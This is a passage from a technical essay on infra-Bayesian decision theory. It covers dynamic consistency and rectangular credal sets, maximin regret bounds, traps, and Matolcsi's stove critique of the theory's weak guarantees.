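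In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, restated in terms of reward, the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting a bit Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3. It first sees another bit X, but has no idea how X is related to Y. Predicting 1 whatever X is guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. If the agent instead conditions each distribution in its set on the X it sees, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this loss of precision dilation. The best the agent can then do is toss a fair coin, which guarantees only ½. This is true for either value of X, so an agent that updates this way would do better if it could avoid learning X. Grünwald and Halpern prove that at least one of the best plans made before seeing X ignores X if the set contains, for each possible distribution of Y, a joint distribution that makes X and Y independent.

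In this example, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps predicting 1, provided that g gives the payoff it would have earned by also predicting 1 in the other case. If it had planned to predict 0 in the other case, the update would now favour 0, and the agent's choice would be consistent with a poor plan that guarantees only 1/3.

An observation can also be evidence about which distribution the bookie chose. Another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples has two models. With numbers filled in, X is 0 with probability 0.99 under the first model and 0.01 under the second. Under each model, Y is 1 with probability 0.99 if X takes the value that is likely under that model, and 0.01 otherwise. In the first game, an agent that sees X = 0 can be almost certain that the first model is right and that Y is 1. Conditioning each model separately ignores how well each predicted X, so the agent is left with probabilities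 of 0.99 and 0.01 for Y = 1 and no reason to prefer either.

The infra-Bayesian agent accounts for how likely the observation was, but the result depends on g. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct prediction whatever X is, and had planned to predict 1 either way. After seeing X = 0, it values predicting 1 at 0.99 and predicting 0 at 0.01. If it would instead have earned nothing had X been 1, the two values are reversed and it predicts 0.

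In the second case, the plan to predict 1 has an expected reward of 0.9801 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second. The plan to predict 0 has an expected reward of 0.0099 under both. The maximin agent therefore chooses to predict 0, which prepares it for the second model, even though its observation was very unlikely under that model. The update only carries out this choice. A prior that gave the first model a separate weight of more than 1% would make the agent predict 1.

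### Rectangular sets and their price

Separate conditioning is dynamically consistent if the credal set is rectangular, the same property that makes the robust Bellman equation hold. Rectangularity here means that any probabilities the set allows for the observations can be combined with any probabilities it allows for what follows each observation, so the agent can consider each branch by itself.

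*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) also proves a converse. If an agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time, ignores payoffs on branches that did not occur, and thinks every event possible, then it is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of distributions is rectangular and it conditions each distribution separately. Grünwald and Halpern showed that, for a single observation and a rectangular set, any choice that is best after conditioning each distribution separately is also part of a best plan. The best choices can also agree with the best plans for some sets that are not rectangular.

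The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, but the two are linked. If there are no yellow balls, there must be 60 black ones, so red has a probability of 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one allows every combination of the two probabilities. It includes an urn with 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls, in which the probability of red is 1/9, and an urn with 90 red balls.

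| Bet wins on | Lower expectation, original set | Lower expectation, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| black | 0 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so it plans to bet on red whatever yellow pays, and separate conditioning gives the same choice. But it has become consistent by ignoring the number of red balls, which was the only thing it knew for certain. It would sell a bet on "black or yellow" for a cent, even though 60 of the 90 balls win.

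Whether the agent has to enlarge its set also depends on what it expects to learn. If the announcement were about whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because red has probability 1/3 under every distribution and black can have any probability from 0 to 1 given "not red". Epstein and Schneider therefore define rectangularity for a fixed schedule of information. If an agent doesn't know which question will be answered, enlarging its set for one schedule doesn't guarantee that it will stay consistent. They accept that requiring dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but point out that without it one needs a further theory of how an agent's earlier and later preferences combine to produce its behaviour.

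Rectangular sets make more sense if the agent's uncertainty is separate at each stage, for example if someone refills an urn between draws without following any known rule. Allowing every combination then loses no information.

Other approaches have related drawbacks. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, propose a rule that works backwards from the last step and ignores payoffs outside the observed event. An agent that follows it may value the same bet differently depending on when it gets the news. The problem also arises for agents that don't take a minimum. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that a condition similar to rectangularity determines when agents with a smoother form of caution can be consistent while ignoring payoffs that can no longer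 occur.

### A belief or a plan

Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent learns that the ball is not yellow, and is about to bet on red because it believes yellow would have paid 0. It is then told that yellow would have paid 1. If it redoes its update with the correct payoff, it bets on black, even though the urn and what either bet can still pay have not changed. This is a serious defect if the updated pairs are supposed to represent what the agent believes about the ball, since the prize for yellow is not evidence about whether a ball that isn't yellow is black.

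The alternative is to regard the pairs as a record of a plan. On this view, the agent's belief about the urn consists of its original credal set and the information that the ball is not yellow, neither of which depends on the prizes. The pairs combine this belief with the payoffs on the other branch to show which action completes the best plan. Correcting the payoff for yellow changes which plan was best, so the action changes too.

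A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why an agent might want to stick to such a plan. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her there. Suppose she predicts correctly 99% of the time, and dying is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. The policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and the policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Once in the city, an agent that considers only what can still happen keeps the money. The infra-Bayesian update still counts the outcome in which he is left in the desert, so an agent that uses it pays. In this problem the policy affects which branch occurs, so a plan can be worth keeping even without any ambiguity. In the urn problem, the only reason to keep the plan is that it had the better guarantee.

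An agent can also have a conditional belief that does not depend on the prizes, and separate conditioning provides one. The value it gives to a bet f is the amount x for which

h(f★x) = x

as long as L has a positive probability under every distribution. In other words, it is the sure payment that the agent would consider as good as the bet if it also received x whenever L did not happen. For red on the urn this amount is 1/3, and for black it is 0. Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, build an update rule on comparisons of this kind. One of their examples is a policymaker who reads that a safety measure works but doesn't know how good the study was. If she would have planned to adopt the measure on such a result, rather than take a sure payoff, whichever kind of study had produced it, she must still prefer the measure after reading the result. This is weaker than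 full dynamic consistency, and it does not ensure that she carries out her best plan when she has to choose between two uncertain options.

The plan reading fits the mathematics better, because g is a payoff and the update can't be calculated without it. But it requires the agent to remember more. A Bayesian can discard its prior after conditioning and use the result for any later reward that depends on what is still uncertain. An infra-Bayesian agent that keeps only its updated pairs has reduced the probabilities and payoffs on the other branches to one constant per model. If those branches contained several outcomes and their payoffs change, the agent has to repeat the update from its original set.

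The case for keeping to the plan is also weaker if the agent has become better at reasoning since making it. Guarantees about learning usually compare an agent's results with what it could expect under its prior, and staying consistent with the prior helps to secure those guarantees. But after more time to compute, the agent may see that its original set of models left out something important, and the update rule gives it no way to add what was missing.

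## What an agent learns when the reward is fixed

Dynamic consistency ensures that an agent carries out its plan, but the plan may still be poor. To show that an agent learns, theorists bound its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with some standard. The usual standard is the reward of the best policy for the true environment. An agent that can't describe its environment is unlikely to find that policy, so infra-Bayesian theory uses a lower standard, the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees.

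### Maximin regret

As before, a hypothesis Λ gives each policy π a credal set Λ(π) over histories, and U is the total discounted reward. The best guarantee under Λ is

G(Λ) = max over π of min over μ in Λ(π) of E_μ[U]

and the maximin regret of a policy π under Λ is

G(Λ) − min over μ in Λ(π) of E_μ[U]

The agent has a class of hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. The class is learnable if one can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that the regret under every hypothesis approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. A γ close to 1 gives the agent time to explore. With γ = 0.99999, the first 1,000 steps account for only about 1% of the possible reward.

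If the true environment satisfies Λ, a learning agent's long-run reward is therefore at least about G(Λ). Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if an agent is guessing bits that are all 0, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 guarantees about half of the possible reward, and the hypothesis that every bit is 0 guarantees all of it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis gets at least about the highest reward that any of its true hypotheses guarantees. The agent benefits from a helpful environment to the extent that its hypotheses describe what makes the environment helpful.

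An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over countably many hypotheses meets this standard whenever any agent can, provided that every hypothesis has some weight. The policy that maximizes the prior-weighted guarantee also has the lowest prior-weighted average regret. If any choice of policies makes the regret vanish under every hypothesis, the average regret of this policy vanishes too. Regret is never negative, so if the average is at most ε, the regret under a hypothesis with weight ζ is at most ε/ζ, which vanishes as ε does.

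### Traps

Some classes are not learnable. In the earlier example, one direction brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. The agent's regret is at least ½ under one of the two hypotheses, whatever it does and however patient it is. Learning theorists call an action with irrevocable bad consequences a trap. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, writes that neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do where there may be traps. He considers this a serious limitation because the real world is full of traps, most notably death.

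The theorems therefore assume that no short series of mistakes greatly reduces long-run reward. The simplest case is a bandit, in which the agent faces the same actions at every step and past actions don't change what each action can yield. In the infra-Bayesian version, each action has a credal set instead of a single distribution. Every class of these bandits is learnable.

Kosoy also proved learnability for environments with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does within its limits. Dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to the start after each one also excludes traps.

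Whether a one-way door is a trap depends on the reward. Suppose two such doors lead to rooms that differ only in colour. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on colour has no regret whichever door it takes. If its reward function later changes so that colour matters, it may be stuck in the worse room.

Merging hypotheses can also make a class learnable. If the merged hypothesis allows either direction to be the good one, an agent that doesn't randomize isn't guaranteed any reward. Every policy then has zero regret, although the agent knows no more about the directions than before.

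### Ambiguity within a hypothesis and uncertainty between hypotheses

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the earlier choice between actions A and B. Action A yields x with probability θ and y otherwise, while B always yields z. Nature may change θ from step to step within the interval that the true hypothesis allows. As before, r₁ gives 1 for x, r₂ gives 1 for y, and both give 0.4 for z.

| Hypothesis | Best guarantee per step under r₁ | Best guarantee per step under r₂ |
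|---|---|---|
| θ in [0.2, 0.8] | 0.4, from B | 0.4, from B |
| θ in [0.2, 0.3] | 0.4, from B | 0.7, from A |
| θ in [0.6, 0.8] | 0.6, from A | 0.4, from B |

If the agent's reward is r₁ and it has only the first hypothesis, always taking B has no regret, so the agent never needs to try A. If θ is in fact 0.8 at every step, the agent gets half the reward it could get, for as long as it runs. This still counts as success under the theory, because an agent isn't required to resolve ambiguity within a hypothesis.

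Adding the third hypothesis forces the agent to explore. If θ is always at least 0.6, an agent that keeps taking B loses at least 0.2 per step. A simple policy avoids this loss by taking whichever action has the higher average reward so far and trying the other one occasionally, and less and less often.

Nature might try to exploit this policy by setting θ to 0.8 for the first 100 times the agent takes A and to 0.2 after that. On average, the agent will take A another 200 times before its average reward falls to 0.4. By then A has yielded about 80 + 40 = 120 over 300 steps, the same as B would have, so the agent's later losses relative to B only cancel its earlier gains. Matolcsi uses the same policy to prove that countable classes of infra-Bayesian bandits are learnable.

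An agent with only the first two hypotheses doesn't need to find out which is true if its reward is r₁, because B is best under both. If its reward is r₂, the second hypothesis guarantees 0.7 from A, so it has to try A. After a million steps with r₁, the agent may therefore have no evidence about A. If its reward then changes to r₂, its low regret so far can't be used to predict how well it will do.

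The agent can even ignore some differences in guaranteed reward. Under r₁, the guaranteed reward is 0.5 under the hypothesis that θ lies in [0.5, 0.8] and 0.6 under the hypothesis that θ lies in [0.6, 0.8], but A is best under both. An agent needs to distinguish two hypotheses only if no single policy is close to best under both.

Some of this is true of any agent that learns for one reward. A Bayesian agent with reward r₁ also has no reason to try A if it is sure that θ never exceeds 0.3. The maximin agent differs in how it treats ambiguity within a hypothesis. If its only hypothesis is that θ may be anything in [0.2, 0.8] at each step, even a long record of A producing x gives it no reason to take A again.

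### How fast an agent can learn

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied how quickly an agent can learn when it has many or infinitely many actions. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the crossing road are unknown constants, but the split of leisure trips between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights.

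Each hypothesis specifies the two constants and leaves the division of trips to nature. In the worst case, all leisure trips take the road with the longer average wait, so the city gains nothing by shortening the wait on the other road. It has to learn only the ratio of the two constants to find the best timing. If the reward counted only the waiting time on the crossing road, the city wouldn't need to learn the ratio, because it would give the two leisure roads the shortest green lights and the longest red lights allowed, whatever the constants were.

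Standard methods don't cover this example. Some assume that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, but drivers' habits change. Others let the environment change arbitrarily and compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. With infinitely many actions, however, these methods require the reward to depend on the action in a regular way. That may fail here, because drivers may suddenly switch roads when a red light becomes a second longer. Kosoy requires only that the credal sets depend regularly on the action. In exchange, she compares the agent with the best guarantee instead of the best action in hindsight.

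Her main result applies when each hypothesis constrains the outcome distributions with linear equations, such as one fixing the expected number of leisure trips. Over N rounds, the total regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. If the best action beats the alternatives by a definite margin, the total regret grows only logarithmically.

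The algorithm is based on a method called upper confidence bounds. In an ordinary bandit with N rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, the method gives a lever that the agent has pulled t times a score of

(average reward so far) + 2√(ln N / t)

and pulls the lever with the highest score. If this optimistic estimate is right, the agent loses nothing. If it is wrong, the pull provides information that lowers the estimate. Kosoy applies the same optimism to hypotheses. Her algorithm acts on a hypothesis that is still plausible and has a high guarantee, which it can calculate only if it knows the reward function. It also observes outcomes as well as rewards, because the hypotheses are about outcomes.

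### Predictions that lean towards the worst case

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to much more general classes of hypotheses. Their setting also covers tasks with episodes, if the policy for a whole episode counts as a single action. The agent again knows its reward function from the start. One part of their algorithm predicts outcomes and another chooses actions.

To choose, the agent considers different ways to randomize over its actions. For each mix of actions and each hypothesis, it calculates in essence

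(best guarantee under the hypothesis) − (predicted reward of the mix) − c × (average squared distance from the predictions to the hypothesis)

and picks the mix whose highest score over all the hypotheses is lowest. A high score means that the agent would lose a lot if the hypothesis were true and would learn little about whether it is. The number c sets how much reward the agent will give up for information. The distance is measured to the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's credal set, so it is 0 if the prediction already lies in that set.

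The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The predictions can't stay far from a true hypothesis, because its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the squared distances between the predictions and a true hypothesis add up to at most ln 200,000, or about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

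Accurate predictions are enough in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not here. Suppose the hypothesis is that a lever's average reward is at least 0.7. The actual average is 0.8, so the hypothesis is true, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction fits the hypothesis, yet the agent keeps expecting more reward than it gets. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards are lower than predicted. Over 10,000 rounds, this keeps the total overestimate of reward below about 470, or 0.047 per round, again with a probability of 99%.

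This bettor makes the predictions depend on the reward. For each action, the market predicts the distribution μ that minimizes

(weighted squared distances from μ to the hypotheses) + (a small multiple of the expected reward under μ)

where the weights are the bettors' shares of the wealth. In the two-action problem, suppose that the hypothesis that θ lies in [0.2, 0.8] has nearly all the wealth not held by the pessimist. Every θ in the interval has a distance of 0, so the reward term decides. With r₁ the market predicts a θ of about 0.2 for action A, and with r₂ it predicts about 0.8. These are the worst-case models for the two rewards. An agent that saved only its predictions would therefore have a distorted picture of A if its reward changed.

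Appel and Kosoy applied the method to two known problems. For the linear bandits Kosoy had studied, the earlier regret bound grew with the square of the number of unknown parameters, while the new bound grows in proportion to that number. Both bounds grow as √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

The other problem is learning a robust MDP in episodes. With H steps per episode, S states, K actions and T episodes, the regret grows no faster than

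H√(S³KT)

apart from logarithmic factors, if the rewards meet a condition that keeps the total for an episode on a scale of about 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If one scales the rewards in the same way and ignores constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after S⁷K episodes. For 5 states and 2 actions, that is 156,250 episodes.

To prove this bound, they replace each robust MDP with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is. For each state and step, the simpler model names one recommended action and a single inequality,

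E[reward + f(next state)] ≥ c

and it allows the other actions to have any effect at all. If f is the guaranteed value of the next state and c is that of the current one, the simpler model has the same best guarantee as the original. Consider the earlier machine, which breaks down with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 at each step. For an owner who wants it to run, the inequality in effect keeps the upper limit of 0.2 and drops the lower limit of 0.05. For someone who wants it to break, the inequality would keep the lower limit and drop the upper one. The algorithm can achieve low regret by learning only the half of the model that matters for its reward.

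Their algorithm for robust MDPs is not computationally efficient. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T, with a factor polynomial in H, S and K. A polynomial-time method exists for two-player zero-sum games, which have the same structure, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves. An agent in a robust MDP sees only the next state, not the distribution that nature chose.

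The general theory also leaves a gap between the algorithm's upper bound on regret and the lower bound that Appel and Kosoy prove for any algorithm. For some classes, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T. For classes in which accurate prediction is possible, the bounds are still close enough to determine whether any algorithm can keep regret below some power of T with an exponent less than 1.

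### A small implementation

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 is much simpler than these algorithms. It handles only problems without lasting states, so its actions can't put it in a worse position later. It stores a belief as a finite list of pairs (m, b), keeping only those that can determine a worst case. At each step, it calculates the worst-case value of each candidate policy, follows the best one and updates the pairs.

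The experiment with a possible disaster combines both kinds of uncertainty. The agent learns from experience which of the two levers pays more often, but it does not assign a probability to whether that lever is dangerous. The published figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that each pull of the dangerous lever had a 1% chance of disaster.

Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with two kinds of Bayesian agent. Greedy agents always took the action with the highest expected reward, while Thompson sampling agents drew a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acted as if it were true. Along with the medians given earlier, the table shows the disaster rate and the regret that only 5% of runs exceeded.

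| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Disaster rate | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 7.5% | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 4.8 |

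The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior did badly because they had little reason to avoid the dangerous lever until it caused a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 pulls is about 63%, which is close to these agents' disaster rates. Thompson sampling hardly helped because it rarely drew a hypothesis the agent considered unlikely.

When almost all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent took the worse lever at nearly every pull. Its regret against the best policy for the true world therefore grew in proportion to the number of pulls, and Aryal and colleagues list this linear regret among the limitations of their work. Once the agent knows which lever is which, though, it can guarantee itself only 0.3 per pull under its hypothesis, by taking the worse lever, because the better one might be dangerous. The agent earned at least that much on average, so it had almost no maximin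 regret, which is all the theorems require for learning.

When Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, it had nothing to learn because they had told it how the predictor worked. They report that it also acted optimally in two similar games, including a version of Death in Damascus, in which Death goes to the city where it predicts the agent will be.

The experiments don't test the situation that mainly motivates such an agent, in which the true environment is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. In the experiment with disasters, every agent had an exact description of the true world among its hypotheses, and the Bayesian agents that failed had given it too little weight. The experiments also involve only two levers or boxes, so they don't show whether the method remains practical with many states and hypotheses.

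### How strong the guarantees are

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism during a research fellowship and concluded that its general performance guarantees are "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might still bring a solution closer. He starts from a problem with ordinary guarantees. An agent with low regret in every bandit with fixed probabilities can still follow a policy of taking a bad action while its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and a good action forever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern breaks after about two steps on average, so this policy loses very little. In an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever.

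Infra-Bayesian hypotheses were meant to help by describing such regularities without describing everything else, but a Bayesian can already learn some of them. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a Bayesian with a Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable sequences and favours those short programs can produce. If every even bit of a sequence is 0, this Bayesian comes to predict the even bits with near certainty, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. Nobody knows whether it also succeeds when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8. The prior is uncomputable, so no real agent can match this Bayesian.

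His main objection concerns an infra-Bayesian agent that knows touching a hot stove always burns its hand, but knows nothing else about the world. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 at each step for leaving the stove alone and 0.9 whenever something pleasant happens. In the worst case nothing pleasant ever happens, so its hypothesis guarantees only 0.1 per step, if it leaves the stove alone.

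The policy of touching the stove after every pleasant event has no maximin regret. Each touch loses the agent 0.1, but only after a pleasant event has given it 0.9, so the worst case is still that nothing pleasant happens. If something pleasant happens at every step, the agent burns its hand at every step after the first.

In general, the theory lets the agent waste the difference between the reward it could get and the best guarantee among its true hypotheses. More detailed hypotheses reduce this waste. Suppose the agent also has the hypothesis that something pleasant happens in at least one of every two steps, which guarantees 0.55 per step. If pleasant events happen only that often, an agent that touches the stove after each one gets 0.5, which is below the guarantee. A learning agent therefore can't keep to this policy, although it could still touch the stove when pleasant events are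 more frequent than the hypothesis requires.

Matolcsi gives a harder example, in which something bad happens at every step whose number is not divisible by a square greater than 1, or about 60.8% of steps. Each bad event reduces the reward by 10, and touching the stove reduces it by 1. The agent has a simple hypothesis that nothing bad happens at multiples of 4 or 9, which allows bad events at the other 66.7% of steps. Nature could reduce the average reward by another 0.59 per step by making all of those steps bad. This is less than the loss from touching the stove at every step, so an agent with low regret can't touch it every time.

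It could still touch the stove at half of the steps, since this lowers its reward by only 0.5. A hypothesis that also covers multiples of 25 reduces the permitted waste to about 0.32 per step. Covering more squares reduces it further but makes the hypothesis longer.

One proposed solution is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything the agent doesn't understand. Matolcsi objects that the average needs a time frame, and an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad events will eventually exceed the limit over any fixed time frame. A time frame that grows with the agent's patience would violate the definition of learnability, which requires the hypotheses to stay the same as γ approaches 1. It would also allow hypotheses that the agent can't test without losing too much reward, such as one on which the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half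 of its effective lifetime.

A commenter replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already learned that the stove burns, and that it is strange for good weather to remove the guarantee that the agent will avoid the stove. The commenter agreed that low regret doesn't rule out touching it. But a natural algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were part of such a policy.

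The commenter also suggested a stricter requirement, that the agent's policy should stay close to optimal when a little random noise is added to the true hypothesis. With noise, pleasant events sometimes happen whatever nature chooses, so touching the stove after them lowers the agent's guaranteed expected reward. The commenter then withdrew the idea, because two hypotheses can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. The exchange ended with the suggestion that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that a stove only does harm, since there is always some remaining hypothesis under which touching it helps. This is a reasonable defence of exploration, but it gives up much of the original hope that an agent could learn one simple fact and then rely on it.

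When Matolcsi wrote, Kosoy's bounds for bandits were still unpublished. The later papers show how fast an agent can learn and extend the results to more kinds of problem. The objection about the stove still applies to them, because they measure regret against the best guarantee. Returning to the stricter comparison with the best policy in hindsight isn't an option either, since Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, for some robust MDPs, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

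The remaining option is to give the agent more detailed hypotheses, so that the best true guarantee is closer to what it could get. In Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the bound on the total prediction error. But it also doubles the number of bettors the agent has to simulate at every step.

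## The argument that incremental learning should depend less on reward

More detailed hypotheses would raise the reward that an infra-Bayesian agent can count on, and an agent would normally acquire them piece by piece. While cooking, for example, it might learn how a stove behaves, and later use that knowledge to heat a room. Under the maximin rule, the reward function seems to hinder this incremental learning.

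1. A learner that improves a partial model piece by piece should gain knowledge it can use under rewards it does not yet have.
2. Under the maximin rule, the reward determines how the agent fills the gaps in its model, what it explores and what it has to find out.
3. Maximin is therefore a poor account of how to act while a model is still incomplete.

If the argument works, it may apply to an agent for its whole life. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* points out that the truth may be too complex to hold in mind, in which case every hypothesis a thinker can consider is incomplete.

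The conclusion also assumes that whatever fills the gaps when the agent acts is what the agent has learned. An agent could instead leave the gaps in its records and fill them only when it has to choose.

### What one piece of news changes

In the earlier problem with two actions, A yields x with probability θ in [0.2, 0.8] and otherwise y, while B always yields z. Both reward functions give 0.4 for z. r₁ gives 1 for x and 0 for y, and r₂ gives 0 for x and 1 for y. Suppose the agent learns that θ is at least 0.5. The table compares a maximin agent with a Bayesian agent that starts with a uniform prior over [0.2, 0.8].

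| Agent and reward function | Value of A before | Choice before | Value of A after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, r₁ | 0.2 | B | 0.5 | A |
| Maximin, r₂ | 0.2 | B | 0.2 | B |
| Bayesian, r₁ | 0.5 | A | 0.65 | A |
| Bayesian, r₂ | 0.5 | A | 0.35 | B |

The news changes the maximin agent's choice only under r₁ and the Bayesian's only under r₂, so for both agents the reward determines whether the news affects their choice. Both can also store the news. A maximin agent with r₂ now has the credal set [0.5, 0.8], and if its reward function changes to r₁, it switches to A without learning anything more.

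The agents differ in how much reward they would sacrifice to learn whether θ is at least 0.5. Under r₁, the Bayesian expects 0.5 without this information. With it, it expects 0.65 from A half the time and 0.4 from B the other half, or 0.525 on average, so it would sacrifice up to 0.025. The result is the same under r₂. The maximin agent would sacrifice nothing under either reward function, because it can already guarantee 0.4 by taking B, and the information might only confirm that B is the better choice.

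*Is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* raises this worry about agents that are supposed to learn what humans want. It asks whether a maximin agent would consider such research pointless, because less uncertainty could only lower the best case and never raise the worst one. Information can raise the worst case once the agent has it, since learning that θ is at least 0.5 raises the guaranteed value of A under r₁ from 0.2 to 0.5. In this example, though, the agent would give up no reward in advance to get that information.

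A maximin agent will give up some reward for information that helps in every case. Suppose one action wins a prize worth 1 with probability θ, another wins it with probability 1 − θ, and the agent knows only that θ is either 0.2 or 0.8. It can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose between the actions. If it could learn θ first, it could guarantee 0.8, so it would give up as much as 0.3 for that information.

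An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior may also give up reward for information when a plain maximin agent would not. Suppose the agent splits the original interval into two hypotheses, [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8], and gives each a weight of ½. Under r₁ it values A at ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35, so it chooses B, which it values at 0.4. If it could learn which hypothesis is true before choosing, it would expect ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.45. It would therefore give up as much as 0.05 in reward to find out, twice as much as the Bayesian agent would.

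The Bayesian's interest in information also depends on the rewards. If z were worth 0.3, the Bayesian would take A whatever it learned, because A would still be worth at least 0.35, so the information would have no value to it. The dependence on reward is therefore a matter of degree, and a single wide credal set makes it worse.

### Planning for a reward that is still unknown

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the agent's reward function is r₁ or r₂, and the agent will see the result before it acts. If it plans to take A in both cases, its expected reward is

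½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½

whatever θ is. Taking B in both cases is worth only 0.4, and the mixed plans guarantee even less. The best plan is therefore to take A under both reward functions, although an agent that had either one from the start would take B. Uncertainty about its future goals gives the agent a hedge.

Once the coin lands, A is no longer a hedge for an agent that considers only the reward function it has, so the agent values A at 0.2 and takes B. The same conflict between plan and choice arises on Ellsberg's urn, where the payoff for yellow corresponds to the payoffs under the other reward function here. An agent that keeps to its plan takes A under r₁ because of what A would have earned under r₂.

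So a maximin agent can prepare for rewards it does not yet have, and may be less pessimistic while doing so, but it needs probabilities for those rewards. If nature could choose the reward function as well as θ, planning to take A would guarantee only 0.2, so the agent would plan to take B.

### Learning a set without a reward

An agent can learn which partial descriptions of the world are true without a reward function. Kosoy proved a version of this in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), before she and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. In her setting, a forecaster sees an infinite sequence of observations and, after each one, gives a probability distribution over everything that follows. It has a countable list of incomplete models, each of which is a credal set over whole sequences, such as the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0.

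If the true distribution belongs to one of these sets, then with probability 1 the forecasts come arbitrarily close to what the set allows, given the observations so far. If the distribution belongs to several sets, the forecasts approach all of them. The forecaster doesn't have to know which sets contain it.

The proof relies on imaginary bettors, like those in Appel and Kosoy's later algorithm. In this proof, the forecaster sets its probabilities so that no bettor can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

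The theorem is an analogue of Blackwell and Dubins's result on merging opinions, but with a weaker kind of closeness. In their result, the forecasts come to match the truth on every event, including those that depend on the whole infinite future. Kosoy uses the Wasserstein distance, rescaled as time passes so that disagreement about the remote future counts for little. The forecaster may become nearly certain that the next even bit is 0 without ever being certain that the pattern will last forever.

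Solomonoff's prior can also learn part of a sequence, but it needs a correction to do so reliably. Some of the programs it covers stop, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider sequences in which an adversary chooses the odd bits and each even bit copies the bit before it. For some of these sequences, the uncorrected prior never becomes reliably confident in the copying rule. Rescaling its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1 makes its predictions of the even bits converge to certainty. Both results come from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011).

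Wyeth and Hutter apply them to an agent by replacing the adversary's bits with the agent's actions. If the environment is deterministic and a program can compute its responses, the corrected predictor learns to predict those responses for any sequence of actions, whatever reward the agent was pursuing when it chose them. But the result covers only the actions the agent takes.

### Counting mistakes

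These theorems only describe what happens in the limit, whereas Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) counts the errors a learner makes along the way. In each round, the learner sees a case and predicts a set of possible labels for it. Each hypothesis also assigns a set of labels to each case, and the true label always belongs to the set that the true hypothesis assigns. A prediction is correct if it contains the true label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. So the learner can't avoid mistakes by predicting every label, though it can leave out labels that were possible but didn't occur.

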